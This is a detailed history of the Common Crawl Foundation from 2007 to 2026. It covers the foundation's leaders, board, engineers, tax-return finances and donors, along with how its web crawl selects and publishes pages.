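# Who has run Common Crawl: leadership, staff and governance from 2007 to 2026

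## 2007 to 2015: Gil Elbaz, the first board and Lisa Green

The Common Crawl Foundation is a small American nonprofit that copies web pages in bulk and lets anyone download the copies free. About once a month, it runs a crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically, and publishes the resulting "crawl" of more than two billion pages. By Common Crawl's count, the archive now exceeds 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes), and more than 12,000 research papers have cited it. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, hosts the archive under a sponsorship programme.

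Filtered Common Crawl pages made up more than 80% of the tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data of OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), Stefan Baack of the Mozilla Foundation found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of the data. The people who run Common Crawl therefore influence many AI models when they decide which pages to copy and on what terms to share them. For most of the foundation's history, very few people ran it, and one of them, the founder, supplied nearly all the money.

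### Gil Elbaz and the case for an open crawl

Gil Elbaz studied engineering and economics at the California Institute of Technology. In 1998 he co-founded Applied Semantics, which first developed AdSense, a system that matches advertisements to the text of web pages. Google bought the company in 2003, for $102 million according to the researcher Dallas Card, and made Elbaz engineering director of its new Los Angeles office. He left in 2007 to start Factual, a data company, and led it until it merged with the location-data firm Foursquare in 2020. Common Crawl's profile *Gil Elbaz* describes Factual's purpose as widening access to good data, while Card describes it as an attempt to keep Google from a total monopoly on large-scale internet data.

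Elbaz started Common Crawl, the nonprofit counterpart, in the same year. In a blog post from about the end of 2011, Common Crawl explained his reasoning. A public copy of the web had become feasible because storage and bandwidth were getting cheaper and large datasets easier to process. Elbaz also thought somebody ought to build one, because the web is the largest collection of information in history and researchers and businesses could do a great deal with it, but few of them could afford to crawl it themselves. He also made the argument at the Web 2.0 Summit in October 2011, where he linked access to data with the pace of innovation; the recording is in Common Crawl's *Gil Elbaz at Web 2.0 Summit 2011* (2011).

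These statements date from about four years after the founding, when the foundation was looking for users and partners, and they read as if written to attract them. But they fit what Elbaz was doing in 2007.

### The founding date

Common Crawl gives 2007 as its founding year. XPRIZE, a prize foundation on whose board Elbaz sits, gives 2008 in its profile *Gil and Elyssa Elbaz*. Cause IQ's tax-data page *Commoncrawl Foundation* lists 2009 as the "year formed" but gives 2007 in its description of the organisation.

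The tax returns resolve most of this. Common Crawl's *Return of Private Foundation* for 2021, held by the nonprofit-data organisation Candid, lists the foundation's receipts from the beginning. The first is $350,000, dated 28 December 2007, with no spending that year. Operations began in 2008. The return lists $140,731 of start-up costs dated 1 July that year, and Card found that the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages, first captured the foundation's website on 28 March. The ruling on its tax category came on 23 September 2009, which probably explains Cause IQ's date.

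So 2007 is right, though the financial evidence puts the founding within that year by only a few days. The blog post from around the end of 2011 is consistent with that date, since it describes the founding as "a little under four years ago".

### What the tax category requires

The 2009 ruling made Common Crawl a private operating foundation, a US category for charities, usually with a few donors, that spend their money on their own programmes instead of on grants. To keep the status, a foundation has to pass an income test and one of three other tests.

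The income test requires the foundation to spend directly on its own activities at least 85% of its adjusted net income or of a notional 5% return on assets it does not use for its charitable work, whichever is smaller. This is very easy to meet for an organisation that is funded by gifts and holds its money in a bank account. Common Crawl's 2014 return, reproduced by the tax-data site Siviq, reports adjusted net income of $15, all of it interest. The foundation therefore had to spend $13, and it reported direct charitable spending of $391,351.

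A foundation can meet the second requirement through its assets, its endowment or the breadth of its support. Common Crawl used the endowment test, which required it to spend $5,392 in 2014, so it never had to show that many people supported it. The rules allowed Elbaz to found the organisation, preside over its board and provide most of its income. Neither the archive's users nor the owners of the copied websites had a vote.

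In exchange, the law requires the foundation to file Form 990-PF each year, a public return that lists its income, its spending, its officers with their hours and pay, and its large donors by name. The foundation must also name up to five employees and five contractors who earned more than $50,000, and disclose certain dealings with insiders, who include large donors and managers. For 2014 it reported no sales to insiders, no loans to them and no payments for their services. The attorney general of California receives a copy of the return. The form does not cover board minutes or the reasons for decisions, so it is much better evidence of who funded the foundation than of who made its decisions.

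### The first board and Ahad Rana's crawler

Carl Malamud, a public domain campaigner who founded Public.Resource.Org, and Nova Spivack, a technology entrepreneur, joined Elbaz on the board of directors in 2008. The returns for 2014 and 2021 list Elbaz as president, Malamud as secretary and treasurer, and Spivack as director. None of them drew pay. Both returns list each of them at two hours a week, which looks more like a standing estimate than a record of time worked.

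This board lasted until the reorganisation that began in 2023. It was small and closely tied to its main donor. Common Crawl shared a mailing address with the Elbaz Family Foundation, through which Elbaz donated, and he signed Common Crawl's 2014 tax return.

An engineer, Ahad Rana, built the first crawler and the system that processed its output. He used Hadoop, open-source software that divides a large job among many computers, and explained the design in a presentation that the foundation shared as Common Crawl's *SlideShare* (2010). The crawler also computed PageRank, a score that rates a page by the links pointing to it. The equipment was modest. The oldest item still being depreciated in the 2014 return was nine servers, bought in January 2009 for $24,084.

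Some early engineering choices were also decisions about what the archive should contain. Common Crawl told users that it removed near-duplicate pages by comparing compact fingerprints of their text, but left spam in because people building spam filters need examples and because it was not sure that removing spam was its job. It also admitted that documentation would have to wait because all its engineering effort was going into the crawler.

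That may be part of the reason the public waited so long for the data. Card found a trial URL search on the website in April 2009, but no downloadable data until a copy of the site from October 2011. In *tokenising the visible english text of common crawl*, Mat Kelcey (2011), an early user, described a 30-terabyte set of pages collected between September 2009 and September 2010, in about 300,000 compressed files. By the end of 2011 the archive held about five billion pages.

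### Lisa Green and the search for users

Lisa Green became director in 2011 and stayed until 2015. She had trained as a physical chemist and held a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley. Common Crawl's profile *Lisa Green* lists her earlier post as chief of staff at Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the standard licences that let authors share their work freely. A biography from the software company Domino Data Lab also mentions time at the bioinformatics start-up NextBio and says Green "launched" the foundation in late 2011. The foundation was almost four years old by then, but its public phase began at that time.

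Despite her title, Green had no seat on the board of directors. She ran the organisation day to day, but she is not on the list of officers and directors in the 2014 return.

The blog post that set out Elbaz's reasoning also contained the plan for this phase. The foundation wanted partners among universities, start-ups, large companies, governments and other nonprofits. It promised a shared collection of code on GitHub, a site where programmers publish software, and asked readers to suggest meetups and hackathons. In December, Common Crawl's tutorial *MapReduce for the Masses* (2011) showed beginners how to analyze the archive in five minutes for 25 cents in rented computing. Common Crawl also began talks with the Open Cloud Consortium about working together. In January 2012 Elbaz and Spivack explained the project on a podcast for entrepreneurs, according to Common Crawl's *This Week in Startups*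 (2012).

In 2012 Amazon took the archive into its sponsorship programme for open data. Until then the files had carried a "requester pays" setting, which charges users who move data out of Amazon's cloud. The same year, the search engine blekko donated information about web pages that it had gathered between February and October, and the foundation used it to improve the crawl and reduce spam. In 2013 Common Crawl replaced Rana's crawler with one based on the open-source program Apache Nutch, and from that November it stored pages in WARC, a standard format for web archives. It is unclear how much of this technical change was Green's doing, because the foundation credits the organisation as a whole in its published history.

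Green explained her views most clearly when she discussed libraries and archives, in a keynote at the Digital Preservation 2013 conference and in the Library of Congress interview *Machine Scale Analysis of Digital Collections* (2014). She argued that people will never be able to read all of a large digital collection, whereas a program could trace the history of a word across one in seconds or minutes. She therefore wanted libraries to keep material in formats that software can process easily, which often rules out PDF. She also recommended putting copies on public cloud platforms, where libraries pay only for what they use and outsiders can find uses that the owner never thought of. Common Crawl already worked this way, so Green was in effect recommending its model to much larger institutions.

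By 2013, several firms were building products on the data, including the image-search company TinEye. That year, Jason R. Smith, Philipp Koehn and colleagues published *Dirt Cheap Web-Scale Parallel Text from the Common Crawl*, the earliest language-processing paper Card knows of that used the archive. They searched it for pages that existed in more than one language, to use as training data for machine translation. A large share of what they found seems to have come from hotel booking sites.

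### The first advisory board

An advisory board formed within months of Green's arrival. Domicone (2012) announced the "recently formed" board on 15 February in *Common Crawl's Advisory Board* and introduced twelve members. Such a board has no legal power over the foundation.

Several of the twelve worked in search or large-scale data. Peter Norvig was director of research at Google, Bill Michels had run a search service at Yahoo, and Danny Sullivan wrote about search engines. Pete Skomoroch of LinkedIn and Pete Warden of the start-up Jetpac were data specialists, and Kurt Bollacker had been technical director of the Internet Archive. Jennifer Pahlka led Code for America, a nonprofit that brings technologists into government, and Kevin DeBré was the foundation's lawyer.

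Two of the fourteen advisers came from the open-licensing movement. Joi Ito, who directed the MIT Media Lab, chaired the board of Creative Commons, and Glenn Otis Brown, a Twitter executive, also sat on it. Two more advisers, Eva Ho and Boris Shimanovsky, came from Elbaz's company Factual. Kelcey joined in August 2012, and Jim Hendler, a computer scientist and advocate of open government data, joined in March 2013. The link to Creative Commons was stronger among the people doing the foundation's work, since Green and Allison Domicone, its programme and policy consultant, had both come from there.

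There is little evidence that the advisers shaped decisions. Kelcey's contribution is the best documented. He published code for extracting readable text from the archive in December 2011, and when he joined, Common Crawl (2012) thanked him for several months of help, including advice to users in its discussion group. Warden wrote a guest post for the blog, according to Common Crawl. Common Crawl's profile *Kurt Bollacker* says he advised on subjects including crawl technology and collaborations, but mentions no particular recommendation. Common Crawl's (2013) announcement of Hendler's appointment focuses on his reputation and what he might bring. The advisers gave useful individual help and lent the organisation some prestige, but none of these sources connects a change in the crawl to the board's advice.

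### Money and paid work

The foundation's returns include a running statement of receipts and spending. The figures below come from Siviq's reproduction of the 2020 return and match those in Candid's copy of the 2021 return.

| Year | Received | Spent |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2007 | $350,000 | $0 |
| 2008 | $400,000 | $202,949 |
| 2009 | $0 | $267,109 |
| 2010 | $275,000 | $215,960 |
| 2011 | $300,000 | $228,326 |
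| 2012 | $242,539 | $291,951 |
| 2013 | $370,750 | $396,282 |
| 2014 | $391,351 | $402,718 |

"Spent" here means running costs plus equipment purchases, excluding accounting charges such as depreciation. Over the eight years, the foundation took in about $2.33 million and spent about $2.01 million. The difference is within $100 of the $324,276 in cash it reported at the end of 2014, which is a good reason to trust the table.

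Up to 2011, Common Crawl received its money in a few large payments around the turn of the year. The $400,000 for 2008, for example, arrived on 31 December and had to last through 2009, when nothing came in. Spending rose by almost three-quarters between 2011 and 2013, as Green's outreach got under way, and from 2012 it exceeded receipts every year.

Microsoft became Common Crawl's second sizable donor in this period. In 2014 it gave $35,000, while the Elbaz Family Foundation gave $347,500, or 89% of the year's contributions. Card puts Microsoft's total at $155,000 in two gifts, so the other gift must have been $120,000.

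It is much less clear who received the money. The foundation reported spending $347,642 on software development in 2014, 83% of its total expenses, and $36,202 on web hosting. It reported no wages, and it entered "NONE" in the section for naming employees and contractors paid more than $50,000. If that is accurate, at least seven recipients shared the software money. Otherwise, the foundation left someone off the list or did not regard the payments as fees for professional services. Its practice had changed by the 2020 return, in which it named a contractor whose pay accounts for the entire software expense.

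Green's pay is unclear for the same reason. The 2014 return has no line that corresponds to a director's salary, so either the foundation counted her pay as software development, someone else paid her, or she worked unpaid. The return also doesn't identify that year's engineers, and the yearly totals in the table don't show what Rana earned before the first year they cover.

In 2015, Green's last year, contributions fell to $250,000, all from the Elbaz Family Foundation. The return for that year, also on Siviq, lists $235,201 for software development, again without naming any recipients. Sara Crouse succeeded Green as director, and the foundation came to rely on a single engineer for a period.

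## 2015 to 2022: Sara Crouse, Sebastian Nagel and a foundation with one engineer

Sara Crouse succeeded Lisa Green as director in 2015, though short accounts of Common Crawl often leave her out. Crouse told users on the foundation's public mailing list that Green had left earlier that year but would remain an adviser. She called the users "a key stakeholder" and promised to ask for their views on the foundation's priorities.

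Crouse also spoke for the foundation in public. Baack's Mozilla study cites a 2017 interview with her for the point that the crawler usually keeps a page's HTML code but not its images or styling. Leaving these out helps the foundation stay within fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The most important event of her tenure for the archive was the arrival of a new engineer, Sebastian Nagel, in 2016.

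### When Crouse's role ended

Crouse's pay is the best clue to when her tenure ended. The tax-data site Intellispect lists contractor pay of $92,394 for Nagel and $87,994 for Crouse beside the foundation's totals for 2022, but neither figure can belong to that year. They add up to $180,388, more than the $170,140 the foundation spent in 2022, and the 2022 return on Siviq shows $108,450 for the top contractor, whose address matches Nagel's.

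If both payments come from a single return, that return must be for 2016, 2017 or 2018. Nagel had not arrived in 2015, and the foundation's total spending in 2019 was $153,806. The returns for 2020 and 2021 list only Nagel, with different amounts.

Of the three years, 2018 fits best. Subtracting both payments from that year's spending leaves $44,904, close to the $46,883 spent on hosting, professional fees and other small bills in 2015. The same subtraction for 2017 leaves $94,150, which would imply some other large expense. For 2016, Nagel would have earned $92,394 in about nine months, a higher rate of pay than he had even in 2022.

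Spending then fell by $71,486 in 2019, roughly what the foundation would save by not paying a director for most of a year. By 2020 no line in its accounts could have covered a director's pay. Crouse's paid work probably ended around the start of 2019, though she may have kept the title longer. The next director arrived in 2023, so Common Crawl seems to have gone at least three years without a paid director.

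### The gap and Nagel's arrival

When Crouse introduced Nagel to the mailing list, she said the organisation had been "without an engineer for some time". She thanked four people who had helped fill the gap: Stephen Merity, Ilya Kreymer, Julien Nioche and Greg Lindahl, who later became the foundation's chief technology officer. Crouse did not say what each of them did or whether the foundation paid them. The foundation's software spending fell by about a third in 2015, which is consistent with a vacancy, although Green's departure may explain part of the fall.

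The gap came as Common Crawl was receiving fewer "seed donations", lists of web addresses from other organisations. The crawler had found new pages mainly through these lists from 2013 to 2016. IBM bought one of the most important donors, the search engine blekko, in 2015. Common Crawl now needed its own way of finding good pages, and this became Nagel's main task.

Nagel started in April 2016. He held a doctorate in computational linguistics and had worked for several years as a programmer in search and data, according to Common Crawl's *Welcome, Sebastian!* (2016). He had also maintained a crawler built on Apache Nutch, the open-source program that Common Crawl had used since 2013, and he chaired the Nutch project. He was an unusually good match because he already helped maintain Nutch and could work on it directly if the crawler needed a change.

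Both announcements describe Nagel as joining the organisation, but its later tax returns list him as an independent contractor based in Germany.

### How one engineer keeps the crawl going

The fullest explanation of the system comes from two interviews Baack conducted in 2023, one with the new director and one with Nagel, the main crawl engineer, whose presentation slides Baack also used. The approach dates from about 2017, but some of the numbers below are from 2023 and may have been lower in earlier years.

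The work begins with the CrawlDB, a database that held about 25 billion known web addresses in August 2023. For each address it stores a score, the date of the last visit and whether that visit succeeded. New addresses come from earlier crawls, from smaller "side crawls" run only to discover pages, and from sitemaps, the files in which websites list their pages. In its 2019 crawl announcements, Common Crawl described one batch of 900 million addresses sampled from 20 million sitemaps and news feeds, and a side crawl that went up to three links deep from the home pages of the 60 million top-ranked hosts and domains.

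A single crawl can cover only a fraction of the database, so software selects what to crawl by ranking domains by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily a crawler can reach a domain by following links. The score for a domain *x* is the sum of 1/*d*(*y*, *x*) over every other domain *y*, where *d* is the smallest number of links leading from *y* to *x*. A domain that links directly to *x* adds 1, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and a domain with no path to *x* adds nothing. If ten domains link directly to *x*, another hundred are two links away, and no others have a path to it, *x* scores 60.

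Common Crawl took the idea from Common Search, a nonprofit search-engine project that closed in 2018. PageRank, which Ahad Rana's first crawler computed, gives more weight to links from important pages. Harmonic centrality treats all linking domains alike, and Nagel's team considered it better at keeping out spam.

The score determines whether a domain gets into the crawl and how many of its pages do. The software then adds or subtracts points for each page to favour those the crawler has never fetched or has not fetched for some time. Finally, it raises or lowers the qualifying score until the selection fits the crawl's maximum size. About half the addresses in each crawl have appeared in an earlier one. Since 2017 the foundation has published monthly crawls, usually of three to five billion addresses each, and nobody has to review the list by hand.

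Nutch spreads the selected addresses over many computers, downloads the pages, extracts their links and records the results in the database for the next round. It obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers should not fetch. Until March 2025 it cut off every download at one mebibyte (about a million bytes) to guard against files that never end, such as internet radio streams. The foundation publishes the results as WARC files, which hold the pages' code, and as WET files, which hold only the text.

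Spam is the one problem that requires regular human attention. Some networks of junk pages link mostly to one another, and a crawler that enters one can keep circling inside it. The director told Baack that pages from one such network could fill 80% of a crawl. Automatic rules catch some of this spam, and staff watch for the rest and intervene when necessary.

#### What Amazon and the users contribute

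Amazon covers what would otherwise be the foundation's largest expense. The archive had reached about 9.5 petabytes by mid-2023, yet CommonCrawl Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for 2023 lists hosting costs of only $43,752 for the whole year. That is less than half a cent per gigabyte, far below any commercial price for a year of storage, so Amazon's sponsorship evidently covers the archive itself. The foundation does not itemize the hosting it still pays for, but it is most likely the computers that run the crawl.

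Users take on a different part of the work, answering one another's questions and exchanging methods on the mailing list. The list received 376 discussion threads between January 2020 and October 2023, about eight a month, which is few enough that one person could keep up, especially with other users helping.

The foundation leaves most of the cleaning to the people who download the data. It does not sort pages by subject or remove hate speech, because researchers might want to study those pages. The nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, for example, found the WET files too poor for training language models, since they included text from navigation menus. It extracted the text again from the WARC files, discarded everything that was not in English and trained a classifier to select the better pages. Other developers then used EleutherAI's version, so neither they nor Nagel had to do this work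 themselves.

#### What remains undone

Nagel told Baack that, with more time, his first priority would be a better spread of languages and regions. The crawler runs on computers in the United States, so a website that exists in several languages may send it the English version. Developers of AI models had also asked for more linguistic variety. The foundation had made some effort. Its 2019 announcements mention two million addresses of pages in 130 less common languages, though this was tiny compared with a crawl of billions of pages.

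Nagel also could not measure how much of the web the archive covers, because nobody knows how large the web is. He said he understood it less every year.

The shortage of staff does not explain every limit. The director thought a crawl ten times larger would be worse because it would have to include many more low-ranking pages. The decision not to filter content is a matter of principle. That principle suits an organisation with one engineer, but it goes back to the foundation's early years, when it declined to remove spam for the same reason.

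### 2020: GPT-3 and a budget of $128,538

In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model it had trained mostly on filtered Common Crawl text and from which it later developed ChatGPT. The Common Crawl Foundation's income that year was $75,000 from the Elbaz Family Foundation and $14 in interest.

The 2020 return, on Siviq, divides the year's expenses as follows.

| Expense in 2020 | Amount |
|---|---:|
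| Software development and maintenance | $82,515 |
| Web hosting | $30,656 |
| Amortization of start-up costs from 2008 | $9,382 |
| Accounting fees | $3,150 |
| Internet subscription | $2,160 |
| Insurance | $595 |
| Taxes and licences | $80 |
| **Total** | **$128,538** |

The amount on the first line is exactly what Nagel was paid. It was 64% of all expenses and more than the foundation's income for the year. No employee earned more than $50,000, and the accounts list no wages. On paper, the foundation ran on one contractor and three board members, who each reported their usual two unpaid hours a week.

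OpenAI must have taken the text in GPT-3 from crawls that already existed, so the 2020 budget did not pay for it. The foundation also spent little in the preceding years, averaging about $222,000 a year from 2016 to 2019 for all its work, including Crouse's. The archive cost more than the foundation spent, since the 2020 return does not list Amazon's storage among its contributions.

In 2020, the foundation still told the tax authorities that the crawl was a "multi-year project that is in the development stage". The same phrase, part of a statement about money set aside for future work, is in the 2015 return, and the foundation seems to have copied it from year to year.

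### Income, spending and dependence on one donor

The figures below for 2015 to 2021 come from the running statement in Commoncrawl Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for 2021. For 2022, the receipts come from Intellispect and the spending comes from the foundation's 2023 return.

| Year | Received | Spent |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2015 | $250,000 | $282,386 |
| 2016 | $250,000 | $236,235 |
| 2017 | $200,000 | $274,538 |
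| 2018 | $170,000 | $225,292 |
| 2019 | $160,000 | $153,806 |
| 2020 | $75,000 | $119,076 |
| 2021 | $330,000 | $141,499 |
| 2022 | $451,418 | $160,758 |

As in the table for earlier years, "spent" leaves out accounting charges such as amortization, so the totals for 2020 and 2022 are about $9,000 lower than those given above. The receipts may be slightly incomplete, because Siviq's comparison of 2020 with 2018 implies revenue of $176,625 in 2018, about $6,600 more than the statement shows.

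Between 2016 and 2020 the foundation's annual receipts fell by 70%. Its spending fell more slowly, and it drew on its savings to cover most of the difference. Card found only two donors, Microsoft and Elbaz, in the tax filings from 2007 to 2022. Elbaz gave about $4 million through his family's foundation, or about 96% of the total.

The danger in this arrangement was clearest in 2021. The foundation began the year with $149,998 in cash and spent almost all of it. The year's $330,000 donation is dated 20 December, and without it the foundation would have ended the year with about $8,500, less than a month's expenses. This need not have been an emergency, because Elbaz presided over the foundation and could presumably see the balance. He may have preferred to give at the end of the year, as he often had in the early days. But the foundation had no other regular donor if he changed his mind,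 lost his money or died.

Relying on one engineer also put new crawls at risk. If Nagel had left, the existing crawls would have remained on Amazon's servers and other programmers could have continued to maintain Nutch. But much of what a successor would need to know, such as how to recognise a spam trap or adjust the selection of pages, came from years of practice on this system. The foundation had already been without an engineer once, in 2015 and 2016, when far fewer people relied on its data. In 2023, Baack put his questions about the organisation's history to Nagel, because the director had been there for only a few months.

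Common Crawl's finances improved before it expanded its staff. Cause IQ lists a $450,000 grant from the Elbaz Family Foundation Trust, an amount close to Common Crawl's total receipts for 2022. Nagel's pay rose from $82,515 in 2020 to $94,548 in 2021 and $108,450 in 2022. By the end of 2022, Common Crawl had about $629,000 in cash, enough for nearly four years of spending at that year's rate. Nagel was still the only person it reported paying more than $50,000.

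## 2023 to 2026: Rich Skrenta, a paid team and new donors

Rich Skrenta became executive director of Common Crawl in 2023, after at least three years in which the foundation seems to have had no paid director. By the end of 2024, the foundation had paid staff, a new board and more than a dozen donors, including the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Skrenta's appointment and earlier career

The month of Skrenta's appointment is uncertain. He had held the post for a few months when Baack interviewed him in 2023, and his profile gives no start date. He does not appear in Commoncrawl Foundation's 2023 return, which lists the original directors, Elbaz, Spivack and Malamud, so they presumably appointed him. How they found him, and whether they considered anyone else, is unknown.

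Skrenta had spent most of his career helping people find things on the web. According to Common Crawl's *Rich Skrenta* page, he founded the Open Directory Project, the news site Topix, the search engine blekko and the restaurant-recommendation service Tobiko. He also ran large-scale crawling and machine-learning teams at Netscape/America Online, IBM Watson and Meta.

The Open Directory Project, also called DMOZ, was a hand-edited catalogue of websites. It began as a company called NewHoo, which Netscape bought and relaunched. We Media's *Meet Chris Tolles* describes it as the world's largest directory of its kind, with Google and AOL among its users. Topix combined news from other sites with a forum. Blekko, a search engine, was the closest to Common Crawl's work, since search engines also have to crawl the web, choose which pages to keep and exclude spam.

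Before IBM bought it in 2015, Blekko had donated data and web addresses to Common Crawl. The purchase probably explains Skrenta's time at IBM Watson, the company's AI division.

### Colleagues from blekko and Topix

Greg Lindahl, the chief technology officer, also joined full-time in 2023. Common Crawl's *Greg Lindahl* lists him as a founder and chief technology officer of blekko. The Org's *Greg Lindahl*, a profile on a business-directory site, says he also founded Tobiko and worked at IBM, so his career overlaps with Skrenta's at three companies. Just before Common Crawl, he was an astrophysicist with the Event Horizon Telescope, which produced the first image of a black hole. He has contributed to the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine.

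Lindahl had advised the foundation since 2012, although he was not among the fourteen advisers it announced in 2012 and 2013. In 2016, Crouse thanked him for helping while the foundation had no engineer. So Lindahl may have brought in Skrenta, rather than the reverse.

Chris Tolles had worked with Skrenta on NewHoo, which he co-founded, and on Topix, where he later became chief executive. The newspaper groups Tribune, Knight Ridder and Gannett backed Topix. Common Crawl's page *Chris Tolles* lists his current role as strategic adviser.

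### From one contractor to a payroll

The foundation's expenses more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. The table groups the entries in the two returns. The 2024 figures come from Siviq.

| Expense | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Salaries | $0 | $476,059 |
| Payroll taxes, benefits and other payroll costs | $45,510 | $142,787 |
| Consulting | $463,669 | $488,261 |
| Travel, meetings and events | $28,910 | $113,243 |
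| Web hosting | $43,752 | $68,728 |
| Everything else | $18,308 | $37,560 |
| **Total** | **$600,149** | **$1,326,638** |

Almost four-fifths of the increase came from the first two lines. The 2023 entry of $45,510 is labelled only "payroll expense", so it may include some wages. Grantable, another tax-data site, lists a figure of $939,000 for 2024, but that excludes officers' pay and depreciation.

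Four people were on the payroll in 2024:

| Name | Position | Hours a week | Pay |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Rich Skrenta | Executive director | 40 | $179,211 |
| Greg Lindahl | Chief technology officer | 40 | $173,283 |
| Jennifer English | Programme manager | 40 | $89,490 |
| Michael Birnbach | Chief financial officer | 10 | $34,075 |

These amounts add up exactly to the salaries in the return, so the foundation had no other employees that year. Together the four worked the equivalent of three and a quarter full-time jobs. Skrenta's salary was more than the foundation's total expenses in 2022.

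The recipients of the consulting money are harder to identify. Nagel earned $130,517 of it in 2023, leaving $333,152. The return lists no other contractor, and no employee, who was paid more than $50,000. If that is right, at least seven people shared the remainder, perhaps including Skrenta and Lindahl.

In 2024 the only named contractor was Thom Vaughan, who earned $84,689 for software development. Nagel continued to work for the foundation but isn't named, most likely by mistake. His pay would have had to drop by more than 60% to fall below the $50,000 threshold, and if the foundation had paid him through a company, it should have named the company.

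The 2024 return appears to contain at least one other mistake. The foundation answered "no" to the question of whether it had paid any insiders, a category that includes officers, yet it reported $386,569 in officers' pay. This doesn't look like concealment, because the law allows reasonable pay for officers and the foundation disclosed the amounts in the same return. It may have copied the answer from the years when its officers were all volunteers.

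### The staff list and the people doing the work

The foundation's website gives the impression of a larger organisation. In 2025, Common Crawl's *Our Team* listed twelve people under "Staff & Volunteers". They included the four people on the 2024 payroll, as well as Nagel and Vaughan. The other six were:

- Pedro Ortiz Suarez, senior research scientist
- Stephen Burns, head of marketing
- Joy Jing, partner manager
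- Kevin DeBré, legal counsel
- Sam Reddy, staff adviser
- Chris Tolles, then executive adviser

The page does not separate paid staff from volunteers or give anyone's hours, so its list is not a staff headcount. Birnbach worked ten hours a week in 2024. DeBré had been the foundation's lawyer since at least 2012, but the foundation spent only $2,168 on legal fees in 2024, so he was clearly not a full-time paid employee.

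The list also omits some people who have worked on the data. One is Laurie Burchell, a senior research engineer in Edinburgh (Common Crawl, *Laurie Burchell*). In *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs*, Vaughan (2025) thanked three other "team members" who are not listed: Malte Ostendorff, Hande Çelikkanat and Damian Stewart. Some of these people may have joined after the foundation last updated the list.

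Some staff have also left. The page's "emeritus" section lists a senior engineer, Jason Grey, and a head of development, Wayne Yamamoto. It also lists Lisa Green, but not her successor, Sara Crouse.

#### Work on languages and coverage

The larger team has taken on two problems that Nagel described to Baack in 2023. One was the archive's uneven coverage of languages. Burchell holds a doctorate in natural language processing and specialises in identifying the language of a text, which is needed to measure or correct the imbalance. In a 2025 update, Common Crawl reported that volunteers had helped it gather 5,535 web addresses in 193 languages. That is few compared with the 2.29 billion pages in the November 2025 crawl, although the crawler could find more pages by following links from them. Skrenta (2026) still described languages as a priority in *Q2 2026 Update*.

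The same 2025 update announced labels from IBM's GneissWeb project that rate the quality of pages and sort them into subjects such as medicine and education. The foundation had previously left this sorting to its users, who can now use the labels to filter the archive without the foundation removing anything.

Nagel's other problem was that nobody could tell how much of the web the archive covered. In November 2026 Michael Paris, a senior research engineer, discussed one approach in Common Crawl's *Measuring what the crawler sees*. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If two crawls of 2 billion pages each had 1 billion pages in common, the same method would estimate a web of 4 billion pages:

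2 billion × 2 billion ÷ 1 billion = 4 billion

The basic method assumes that nothing enters or leaves the population between catches. Paris points out that this does not hold for Common Crawl, because its crawling policy changes the population. He therefore published an interactive simulation of a model with two parameters, coverage and retention. It estimates the share of the pages the crawler could reach, rather than the size of the whole web.

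#### The team in late 2026

More people now share the work of publishing crawls. Common Crawl credited Luca Foppiano, a senior engineer, as an author of the February 2026 release, and credited Paris and Nagel for the August release. Vaughan had become principal engineer by September, according to Common Crawl's *CommonsDB, ISCC, Spaghetti, and Meatballs*.

The foundation therefore depends less on Nagel than it did in 2020, but he remains central. According to his Common Crawl staff profile, he is responsible for running and maintaining the crawler. Someone who can write a release announcement can't necessarily run the crawl, and it is unclear whether anyone else could take over from him at short notice.

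Skrenta was still executive director in June 2026. That month, Common Crawl's *Jobs* page invited developers, researchers and others to apply but listed no specific openings.

### The new board and advisers

Spivack and Malamud left the board at about the time the foundation began paying staff. The 2023 return lists both of them, while the 2024 return lists Elbaz as president and Eva Ho as a director. Form 990-PF must list everyone who served at any point in the year, so according to the returns, both men had left before 2024 began. The exact date is less certain because the 2023 list omits Skrenta, which suggests that the foundation may not have updated it.

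The returns include no reason for the departures, and neither man is on the website's emeritus list. Both had served since 2008, so they may have wanted to stop.

Ho was vice-president of marketing and operations at Elbaz's company Factual when she joined the first advisory board. Common Crawl said then that she had served on the boards of several nonprofits. Like Elbaz, she is unpaid. The 2024 return lists her as working one hour a week and him as working two.

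The website also lists Birnbach on the board as treasurer, and Elbaz as chairman. Birnbach is the paid head of finance and operations, and he signed the 2024 return. A treasurer can be an officer without a vote, so the board may have only two voting members, the founder and a former colleague from his company, or three if Birnbach votes. The old board had two members from outside Elbaz's companies.

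The foundation reported no changes to its bylaws in 2023 or 2024, so the rules seem to have stayed the same when the new directors took over. Skrenta runs the organisation without a seat on the board, as Green did.

In 2025 the advisory board had six members: Kurt Bollacker, Hugh Marbury, Lilith Bat-Leah, Praveen Paritosh, Lesley Gold and Mike Markson. Only Bollacker remains from the first board's fourteen members of 2012 and 2013, although Ho and DeBré have moved to other roles.

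### The donors of 2023 and 2024

Elbaz had supplied about 96% of the foundation's donations up to 2022. In 2023 his share fell below 40%, even though he gave more than he had the year before. The returns list these gifts:

| Donor | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Elbaz Family Foundation | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Anthropic | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| OpenAI | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| "Schmidt Foundation" | – | $250,000 |
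| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm | $100,000 | – |
| Stanford University donor-advised fund | $100,000 | – |
| DuckDuckGo, a search engine | $50,000 | – |
| "Computer Communications" | – | $35,000 |
| Allen Institute for AI | $25,000 | – |
| Anaconda, a software company | – | $25,000 |
| Constellation Network | – | $25,000 |
| Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | – | $25,000 |
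| Skye Global AI | – | $25,000 |
| Peter Zhang | – | $25,000 |
| Microsoft | – | $20,000 |
| AT Kearney, a consultancy | – | $15,000 |
| Civic Ventures, a nonprofit that operates as CoGenerate | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Not on the list | $10,251 | $10,043 |
| **Total** | **$1,297,751** | **$1,467,543** |

Elbaz gave 38.5% of the total in 2023 and 34% in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI together gave exactly as much as he did in both years. Amazon stores the archive but is not in the table because the form does not count donated services as contributions.

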